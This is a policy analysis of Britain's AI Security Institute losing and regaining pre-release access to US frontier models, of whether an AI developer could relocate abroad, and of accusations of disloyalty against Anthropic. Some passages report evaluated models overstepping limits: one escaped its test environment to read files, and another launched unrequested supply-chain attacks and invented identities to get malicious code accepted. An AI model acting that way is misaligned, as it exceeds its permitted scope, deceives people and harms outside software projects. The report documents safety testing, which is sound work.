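Anthropic's own security problems are another possible explanation. eWeek reports that the company had paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident connected with AISI's testing, which it blamed partly on failures in security controls. That pause could have kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI without any White House involvement. But some outside testing went ahead, since Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 mentions an external partner that saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. According to ITPro, comparable American organisations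 also had access. A general pause would not explain why Anthropic left out the British testers but not the American ones.

Leaving out AISI removed a useful check on Anthropic's claims. eWeek reports that Anthropic had found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5. AISI could have checked whether the improvement was real before the model went to customers.

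### The White House's request

Politico reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment and the White House did not reply, Stan reports. There is therefore good evidence that officials made the request, but its wording and date are not public. If they made it before 1 September, it probably explains the Mythos 5.1 omission. If they made it later, Anthropic may have held the model back before being asked, anticipating what officials wanted.

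A senior administration official told Politico that the US wanted to review new models first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

This is a reasonable argument. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and US agencies could use the delay to look for flaws in their own systems. Wider sharing increased the risk of a leak, as in the April dispute over Mythos. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which belongs to Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. American officials might hesitate to give even a close ally's intelligence service an early look at weaknesses in American networks. They were also asking only to delay British testing.

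The request also resembled the voluntary early access for US agencies that Executive Order 14409 had called for. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether the September request followed the framework or went beyond it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports growing concern about this secrecy and British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

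The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model, but AISI had tested Astra before launch. It published the results on 28 September, four days after Politico's story (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The policy could still have been consistent if US agencies had finished with Astra before AISI received it, or the request may have come too late to affect that model.

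It isn't clear how many models AISI missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to three models the companies released on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but Politico and Bloomberg identify only one withheld model, from the Mythos line.

### How voluntary was it?

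Published accounts disagree on whether the White House asked or ordered companies to stop sharing. Reuters and Politico describe a request, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop. The difference matters because a company can lawfully refuse a request. The government has published no such order, so "request" is the safer word.

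Both companies had reason to take a request seriously, though. The same office was one of two that asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives pointed out then that the voluntary process in the June order did not exist yet. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The June export controls had already affected Anthropic more severely than the June request affected OpenAI.

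So a developer that received the September request could refuse, but it would have expected trouble. Refusing AISI, which had no legal right to the model, was far less risky.

Anthropic had the most reason to want foreign support, yet it is the company known to have withheld a model. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, had given AISI its new flagship. If the British tie worked as a hedge, one would expect the reverse. A company in trouble with its host state may need foreign support more, but it also has less freedom to annoy the host state to keep that support. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it covers only two companies and there are gaps in what is known about the timing.

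### Why the request was withdrawn

The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October. According to Butcher, it said the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. The next day Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

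There is little other direct evidence. It shows that the policy changed and that British ministers had asked for the change, but the explanation of why it changed comes from the British side, which had an interest in taking credit.

**British diplomacy** fits the timing. President Trump met the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, although it isn't known whether they discussed AISI. Narayan also credited a recent AI summit involving King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Britain was also asking for much less than in June, when it sought an exemption from the export controls. This time it wanted access for one government institute that already had experience with these models, and it's plausible that ministers got it by asking.

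**The developers' wishes** may have mattered too, but this is mostly guesswork. While the June order was being drafted, companies had already worried about being kept from allied testers. Anthropic had said publicly that it wanted to expand access to international partners. OpenAI kept working with AISI after the institute published embarrassing findings about Astra. In simulated tests, the model launched complete attacks on outside software projects in 29.2 percent of runs, though AISI had only asked it to do a cybersecurity exercise. It invented identities to get malicious code accepted. A company that merely tolerated AISI might have welcomed an excuse to stop after those findings. But there is no record of either company asking the White House to change its mind.

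Reuters saw **a wider change in US policy**, towards a softer line on international safety work. Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules, but on 9 October his new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The news about AISI came two days later. The evidence for a softer line is mixed, because a duty to report incidents gives the US government more control over developers and needn't involve allies. Trump had also called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" less than three weeks before. Butcher also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a recent agreement in which AI companies promised to regulate themselves. The accord looks more like an effort to keep rule-making in American hands than a new enthusiasm for international cooperation.

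The policy may also have partly served its purpose. The official who defended the request had said that the models would go to partners once the US had reviewed them and secured its own systems. If American agencies had finished with Mythos 5.1 by October, they had less reason to keep it from AISI. This would not fully explain a promise about future models, however, and both the Telegraph and Bloomberg treated the change as a real reversal.

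The four explanations are compatible. The direct evidence is strongest for British lobbying, and the US government would have found Britain's request easier to accept if US agencies had already done most of their work. It is unclear from the reports whether US officials will still go first. AISI could receive models after the Americans but before the public, which would give Britain most of what it wanted with very little disadvantage to the US.

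### What AISI tested afterwards

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Apparently, since its system card includes AISI's cyber tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | By late September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
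| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes, from 10 to 13 November |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest sign that the reversal was real. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version over four days in November. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November and gave the model its top "Critical" rating for cyber capability. Under the old policy, one would expect Washington to hold back such a model, because it had wanted to check dangerous hacking ability before anyone else saw it.

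OpenAI also gave the institute more access than public users get. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It used a new simulated company network, Zero Energy. Earlier AISI networks had a weak route for models to find, but this one had none that its builders knew of. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

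According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no human defenders were watching the test network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. AISI still concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating. The NCSC, which had reviewed the network's design, told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. Britain was using early access to prepare its own defences, much as American officials had wanted to do in September.

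The evidence about Anthropic is much thinner. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four weeks after Narayan's announcement, and it is unclear whether AISI saw either model before release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, a more open arrangement than the one Anthropic announced for Mythos 5.1. The system card had at least one outside contributor, the American evaluation group METR. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's report on the model's capabilities.

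The December report doesn't either. Thesis9 notes that AISI had not yet run another company's models on Zero Energy, though AISI plans to. AISI might have tested Mythos 5.2 in other ways, or have unpublished results. For now, the restored access is well documented for OpenAI, which had given AISI its flagship in September anyway, but less so for Anthropic, where access had visibly broken down.

### Did Britain's value to Washington save the tie?

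On the reading least favourable to hedging, the episode shows that even a developer's most established link with a foreign government lasts only as long as the host state allows. AISI had tested Anthropic's models for years, but the company still left it out. The US government was able to influence an arrangement that involved no foreign sales and, as far as anyone knows, it did so just by asking. AISI regained access when Washington agreed.

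But the tie came back within about six weeks, arguably because Britain had something the US government wanted. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Bloomberg. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Its September report on Astra gave American officials a detailed account of how an American company's model might misbehave, at no cost to the US. Cutting AISI off would have left Washington relying more heavily on CAISI, which has far less money.

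This argument is plausible, but it has two problems. First, US officials already knew what AISI could do when they made the request, so something else must have changed by October, unless the officials who valued AISI were not the ones who had written the request. Second, no American official is on record citing AISI's usefulness as a reason for the reversal. The argument rests on what Britain could have offered rather than on any known bargain.

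Even if it is right, it gives developers limited comfort. Britain would have used its value to Washington to recover its own access, which happened to suit companies that like AISI's testing. It didn't have to defend Anthropic's contracts or right to sell models abroad, which would be much harder to ask for. This kind of help seems most likely to work when the request is small and the foreign government wants the result for itself. The dispute also cost Anthropic very little directly, since AISI doesn't pay for models, so the case is better evidence of whether the tie would survive a crisis than of how much protection it would provide.

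Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A developer counting on British support against Washington would face the same uncertainty, because the White House could repeat its request when the next model is ready.

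## Could a frontier developer move away from its host state?

A developer that can't rely on foreign governments to defend it in Washington might think about leaving. An American AI company could list its shares abroad or relocate many of its staff within months, but it would need years to replace its computing capacity, and the US government could block the transfer of its most capable models at any point. Britain tried to draw more of Anthropic to London in 2026 and got a larger office but no share listing. Two companies had difficulty leaving other host states. Yandex gave up almost its whole business to get out of Russia, and Manus moved from China to Singapore, but Beijing still reversed its sale to Meta.

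### Britain's offer to Anthropic

In April 2026, a month after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that officials in Britain's technology department had drawn up proposals to attract the company. According to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, the proposals ranged from a larger London office to a dual listing, in which Anthropic's shares would trade in both Britain and the United States. Downing Street supported the work. Officials planned to present the proposals to Dario Amodei in late May, when he was due to meet European customers and policymakers. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had already written to invite the company to move to the city.

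One person close to the offer called a British listing "the dream" but unlikely, according to National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*. Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, said the government's efforts were about "talent", not a listing. Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain at the time, roughly 60 of them researchers.

Britain did get the office. By June, Anthropic had taken space in London for 800 people, about four times its workforce there (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). But the company chose an American listing. In its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq, and the cover mentions no other exchange. The shares began trading there in November after a record $81.3 billion sale (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).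 It is unclear whether Amodei's visit went ahead or what officials offered him.

The new office is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted a refuge. Constantin reports that AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London office space in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the US government, opened its first permanent British office during the same boom. Constantin attributes the boom to talent and money, both of which Anthropic needed.

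Even the full British package would have left Anthropic under American control. A second listing would have brought British shareholders and another set of disclosure rules, but the company would still have been a Delaware corporation run from San Francisco. Researchers in London can lose access to their own employer's models, as Anthropic's foreign staff did in June. A foreign office still gives a company a head start if it wants to move fully, since 800 people could keep far more of the work going than 200.

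### What could move, and what the US could stop

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company of Anthropic's size that had made no preparations.

| Part of the developer | Could it move? | How fast? | What could the US government do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Yes, if the board and shareholders agreed | Months to a year | Continue to tax it as an American company |
| Share listing | Yes, or the company could add a second one | Months | Little directly |
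| Staff | Many could, if they were willing and got visas | Months to years | Restrict what they share with foreign colleagues |
| Model weights | Yes, as an ordinary file transfer | Hours or days | Require an export licence |
| Computing | Only by building or renting it again | Years | Restrict the chips that go into it |
| Chips | Some could, but new ones would still be American designs | Months to years | Require licences, even for chips made in Taiwan |
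| Investors | They needn't move | No move needed | Put pressure on the American ones |
| Customers | They needn't move, though some might leave | No move needed | Stop federal agencies from buying |

Moving a developer's legal seat is mostly paperwork, and Anthropic's share structure might make it easier. According to Anthropic's filing, a company organised by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters, and a trust elects most of the board. The founders and the directors the trust elects could probably approve a move that outside investors disliked. Strategic business partners would have little say as shareholders, because most of their stock is non-voting.

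Reincorporating abroad would achieve little by itself. Since 2004, US tax rules have treated a relocated company as American if its former shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent. The US government would also keep its power over every employee and data centre that stayed in the country. The move might even help the Pentagon's legal case, because Congress aimed section 3252 at foreign suppliers and Anthropic would then be one.

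### When moving a model counts as an export

Under US export rules, an export is any transfer of a controlled item out of the country, including over the internet. Copying model weights from a server in Oregon to one in London is therefore an export, even if the same company owns both. The rules also cover "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. For an AI developer this could include source code, training methods and notes on failed experiments. Explaining a controlled method to a British colleague in San Francisco would also count as an export, known as a "deemed export".

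Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination and who will use it. After the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the January 2025 rule on model weights, a developer could probably send most of its models to an ally such as Britain without a licence, unless the Commerce Department had written to it to require one, as it did to Anthropic in June. Such an order can cover both people who log in directly and foreign staff whose office software sends requests to the model in the background, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

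A developer planning to leave might try to copy its weights abroad before officials noticed. The plan would be hard to keep secret, because a move would involve the board, lawyers, landlords and hundreds of staff. Even if it succeeded, the Commerce Department could still forbid the developer to pass the weights to a new foreign owner, because American technology remains subject to US export rules after it leaves the country. Executives who ignored the ban would risk prosecution if they returned to the United States.

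According to Zhou, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that people of certain nationalities may need authorisation to see its technology or source code, even inside the United States. It also said that new restrictions on its models could last longer than those in June, and that it had voluntarily reported breaches of export rules. A company with that record would take a serious risk by moving in a hurry.

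The US government has less control over people. An American researcher can normally take a job in London without anyone's permission and use what they already know, but the restrictions on sharing controlled technology still apply there. In October 2022 the Commerce Department also barred Americans, wherever they worked, from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and some stopped work within days. Congress limited this power to a few purposes, such as weapons and foreign military intelligence, so using it against a laboratory in London would be hard to justify.

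### Computing would take longest

Anthropic has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion and had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some of that computing may be abroad, but the company could not afford to abandon its contracts and buy the same capacity again elsewhere. National Technology News reports that one agreement, with Google and Broadcom, is for several gigawatts starting in 2027. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and few countries could quickly supply several gigawatts to one customer.

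Buying computing from a foreign supplier doesn't necessarily help a developer move away from its host state. In October the British firm Nscale was in talks with Anthropic on a second computing deal, worth $45 billion, according to *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026). Nscale builds data centres in the United States as well as in Europe, so the machines Anthropic uses may still be on US territory.

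A data centre in any country will probably contain chips designed by Nvidia, Google or Amazon. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, but US export rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The US government has generally let close allies buy such chips freely. It might be less willing to do so for an ally that one of America's leading AI companies had just moved to.

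### Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's largest search engine. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, nearly all its users, engineers and revenue were in Russia, and a foundation set up in 2019 to protect Russian interests could veto important transactions. Yandex still looked well protected against the Russian state because its parent company, Yandex N.V., was Dutch and had traded on Nasdaq since 2011.

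Nasdaq suspended Yandex's shares within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In November 2022 the company's Dutch parent said it was considering a break-up, and on 5 February 2024 it agreed to sell the Russian business to local managers and investors for 475 billion roubles, then about $5.2 billion. That business accounted for more than 95 percent of the group's revenue. Russia required owners from countries it considered unfriendly to sell at a discount of at least 50 percent. Investors had valued the whole group at about $30 billion in late 2021, but the war had destroyed much of that value before the state imposed its discount.

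The sale closed in July 2024. The Dutch company kept a cloud-computing business, a data centre in Finland, three smaller ventures and about 1,300 employees. It renamed itself Nebius, and its shares resumed trading that October. Investors including Nvidia put in $700 million in December. In September 2025, Nebius won a contract from Microsoft worth at least $17.4 billion.

Nebius has done very well, but through a new business built abroad with new money. The search engine, the taxi service and most of the engineers stayed in Russia under new owners. The foreign seat and listing helped because they left shareholders with a company outside Russia that could receive the proceeds and start again. But they did not let the parent take its main business along, and even this partial exit took almost two and a half years from the invasion.

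### Manus

Manus left its host state before any public dispute. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it released an AI agent that could browse the web and write reports with little supervision. That summer it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com. Meta bought it for about $2 billion in late December, less than ten months after the product launch.

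Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it and other departments would examine the deal. In March officials summoned Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then stopped them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters account relayed by Quartz (2026). Former Manus employees kept working at Meta's office in Singapore, where Beijing couldn't easily reach them.

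On 27 April, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for national security ordered the parties to cancel Meta's purchase of Manus, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. The published order was a single line prohibiting foreign investment in Manus (quoted in Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Officials privately gave the companies several weeks to reverse the deal and restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*.

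Meta complied, although it is an American company and had said the purchase was legal. The founders' position may have influenced it, as may its own revenue from advertisers in China, which was about $18 billion in 2024. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion towards a buyback (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, would pay $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would have undone its move.

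In September, Manus resumed independent operations under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Some customers lost data they had created since the sale. Manus's ownership was still unsettled, with talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). It isn't clear what price Meta finally received or whether the founders may travel again.

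Manus moved early, but that didn't protect it from Chinese intervention. Beijing tolerated the move for months, then intervened once an American company had bought the technology. A host state may care more about who controls a developer's work than about where the developer is registered.

### How far the two cases carry over

An American developer would have better legal protection than Yandex or Manus had. US officials can't normally hold a chief executive in the country to force a company to reverse a sale, and the developer could challenge an order in court, as Anthropic did over its designation. But the US government also reviews foreign investments, through a committee known as CFIUS, and has done so retrospectively. In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to give up Musical.ly, an app it had bought almost three years earlier and merged into TikTok. CFIUS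 might have no power over a developer that changed its registration while Americans still owned most of the shares. It would have much more power if a foreign fund or company took control, which is the most likely way to pay for new computing.

An American developer would face greater practical difficulties than Manus or Nebius did. Manus relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it could leave China without moving a frontier training operation. Nebius started small and grew by buying American chips with help from American investors. A developer leaving the United States would need huge numbers of those chips at once, and the country it was leaving controls them. If it had to wait two years for new data centres, as long as Yandex waited for its sale, its models could fall far behind its rivals'.

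A gradual move would be less disruptive. The developer could put each new data centre and research team abroad and let the American share of its work shrink over five or ten years. But that would give the US government plenty of time to notice, and the developer would depend on American chips and goodwill throughout.

### Would Washington believe a threat to leave?

In the exit game that Clark and his co-authors describe, a threat to leave works only if the developer has somewhere acceptable to go and the host state would be worse off without it. The Pentagon has tried to show that it doesn't need Anthropic. In June it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models (Fortune, 2026), and Pete Hegseth boasted of having thrown Anthropic out "forever". Both statements were partly bravado, made during a dispute, but the Pentagon did have other suppliers.

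Other parts of the government would care much more, because if Anthropic left, the US would lose jobs, tax revenue and part of its lead over China. But the prospect of those losses would also give an administration a strong reason to stop the company from leaving, and it could use export controls to do so.

Anthropic doesn't have much reason to threaten to leave either. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Losing all of them would cost far less than rebuilding the company in another country. Only a lasting ban on selling its best models, or something equally damaging, could make a move worthwhile, and such a ban would probably stop it from taking those models with it.

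Researchers could leave more easily than the company could. Mistral's three founders left Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023 to start a French competitor, although they already worked in Paris. If an administration treated a developer badly enough, some of its best people might start competitors in London or Toronto, without the weights but with much of the knowledge needed to train new ones. American officials would have good reason to worry about that, but it would hardly help the developer, because it would lose those people too.

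## Do foreign ties lead to accusations of disloyalty?

US officials and politicians seldom accused AI developers of being too close to a foreign government in 2025 and 2026. They aimed most of their hostility at Anthropic, over its politics, contract terms and warnings about AI. No official is on record as calling a developer disloyal for signing a memorandum with an ally or letting British testers see a model. The accusations involving other countries concerned Chinese employees, chips in the Gulf and European rules on online speech.

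### The accusations by subject

| Subject | What officials or politicians alleged | Foreign government involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Anthropic is left-wing and opposes the administration | No |
| Military control | Anthropic wants a veto over operations | No |
| Recklessness | Anthropic would not fix a weakness in Fable 5 | No |
| Regulatory capture | Anthropic frightens the public to get rules that suit it | No |
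| Foreign staff | Anthropic's Chinese employees might have to help Beijing | Yes, China |
| Foreign money | Gulf partners might let American technology reach China | Yes, the Gulf states and China |
| Dealings with foreign governments | Foreign officials press companies to censor Americans | Yes, mainly the EU |

Three of the seven subjects involve a foreign government. The complaint about staff does not concern foreign ties, since Anthropic has none with Beijing.

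The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, came closest to an open charge of disloyalty. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, he accused it in a post of "arrogance and betrayal" and promised the military "a better and more patriotic service". President Trump had posted about an hour earlier that it was a "radical left, woke company". *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reprints both posts, and neither mentions a foreign government. Hegseth said Anthropic had betrayed American troops by trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Dario Amodei had already answered this charge the day before, saying that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

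The US government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for foreign enemies that no American company had received before, as Judge Rita Lin noted in the same order.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had attacked Anthropic on different grounds. He accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated AI's dangers to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Days later he said the company had consistently positioned itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* summarises Amodei's reply, which quoted Vice President Vance and listed the company's federal contracts, support for Trump's AI action plan, hiring of former Trump officials and preference for a single national standard.

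The National reported that Sacks repeated the charge in June 2026, after leaving the government. He also said officials had asked Amodei to fix the weakness in Fable 5 and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the problem, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

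Anthropic's warnings could still make its foreign ties easier to attack. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that frontier developers spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons, partly to keep out competitors. The US government then accepted that AI was that dangerous but not that private companies should be in charge of it. If a model is like a weapon, letting another country test it before release sounds much worse than an ordinary software test.

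Officials have acted on a similar idea without accusing anybody of disloyalty. In September they argued that US agencies should see American companies' models before Britain's AISI does, which implies a mild expectation of loyalty. Trump's "globalist scheme" remark that month was harsher, but he was attacking international oversight of AI rather than the chief executives who had asked for it.

In the bargaining model described earlier, foreign ties could make a sanction more likely by arousing suspicion. The public accusations contain little evidence that this has happened. Officials may have said more in private, and they already had many other complaints about Anthropic.

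### The argument about foreign staff

The Pentagon raised the nationality of Anthropic's employees in a court declaration. In the declaration, quoted in JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks*, under secretary Emil Michael stated that Anthropic employed "a large number of foreign nationals", including many from China. He warned that they might comply with China's National Intelligence Law, a 2017 statute that requires citizens and organisations to help the state's intelligence work.

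The danger is real. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. But the Pentagon still buys AI from Google. Michael acknowledged that other American laboratories might have similar risks, but he thought their security practices and record of trustworthy behaviour reduced them. "Anthropic's case, however, is different," he wrote, because of how its leaders had behaved towards the military. He therefore objected more to Anthropic's management than to its Chinese staff.

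Lin's March order does not discuss foreign staff, and her August ruling doesn't appear to either. In the August ruling, she found that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which she said left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic. She also noted that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. An investigation that long would normally examine foreign influence, so the Pentagon had presumably known about the company's foreign staff for some time.

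Foreign staff do not seem to have been among the D.C. Circuit's main reasons for upholding the other designation either. The California case is still on appeal; *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) lists the government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit as open in October. So far, the staff argument has not visibly decided either case.

Nationality mattered more in June, when the Commerce Department's order cut off all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. According to a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the order covered even green card holders. Export rules normally treat them like citizens. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, called it "absurd" that American AI chips could go to China while a Canadian with a green card could not use a leading American model in the United States.

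A developer that opens offices abroad will employ more foreigners and so expose itself further to orders like this one. But Michael's warning was about China, so an office in London or Tokyo would not add much to that worry.

### The House Judiciary Committee's subpoenas

In February 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed eight companies for their communications with foreign governments. He wanted to know how they complied with foreign laws, court orders and other efforts to remove online speech. The committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) lists the recipients as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X.

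Jordan presented the companies as victims. He told CNBC that he wanted to "help American companies" and called foreign governments' demands a "shakedown". MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy site that supports his campaign, quoted the interview. Meta had already asked for this kind of help when Mark Zuckerberg promised to work with Trump against foreign regulators. Some of the companies probably welcomed a subpoena because it gave them a legal reason to disclose what European officials had asked of them.

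Jordan sent OpenAI its own subpoena that November. MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025) reports that the subpoena covered decisions about content moderation and that the committee cited ChatGPT's status under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The subpoena was not about data centres or safety testing.

The House Judiciary Committee wrote to ten companies in March 2026, this time including OpenAI, xAI and Reddit. By then the companies had handed over thousands of documents, according to its *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). Anthropic was not on either list. The people punished in this wider campaign were Europeans. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, from the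 United States, along with four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

The subpoenas did not treat contact with a foreign government as disloyal, but they showed developers that Congress can read their foreign correspondence. A letter asking Australia or the EU for protection against the US government would be very embarrassing if a committee published it. A developer that wanted such protection would have good reason to ask for it in conversation rather than in writing, which may partly explain why so little written evidence of hedging exists.

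### Gulf money

Deals with Gulf states have raised the most specific security fears. In May 2025, while Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus there. OpenAI agreed to operate a one-gigawatt part of it with Oracle, called Stargate UAE, which G42 is building. G42 is an Emirati company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

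G42 had used equipment from Huawei, and in January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's ties to China. G42 says it has since removed the equipment and sold its Chinese investments. Critics of the 2025 plan feared that someone might smuggle the campus's chips to China, or that Chinese companies might rent time on them over the internet. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained that nobody had explained how the Gulf states would prevent this. Others objected to putting so much American computing in an autocracy, regardless of its alliances.

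The US government attached conditions, and the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. The Commerce Department then approved chip sales in stages. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips under strict security and reporting requirements.

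Official approval protected OpenAI well against a charge of disloyalty, because its Gulf project was part of the president's own foreign policy and the administration could hardly condemn it. Critics attacked the administration instead. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that, days before Trump's inauguration, people working for Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company for $500 million. Democrats asked whether the chips were a favour in return. The White House denied any conflict of interest. The technical worry about China also remained, because a licence does not make a data centre secure.

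Anthropic was slower to take Gulf money. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds, CNBC reported. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the region. He wasn't happy about enriching dictators, but he thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success". He still opposed building the largest data centres there, because he thought control over computing gave a government much more power than a passive shareholding. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Tahnoon also chairs, joined Anthropic's February 2026 funding round.

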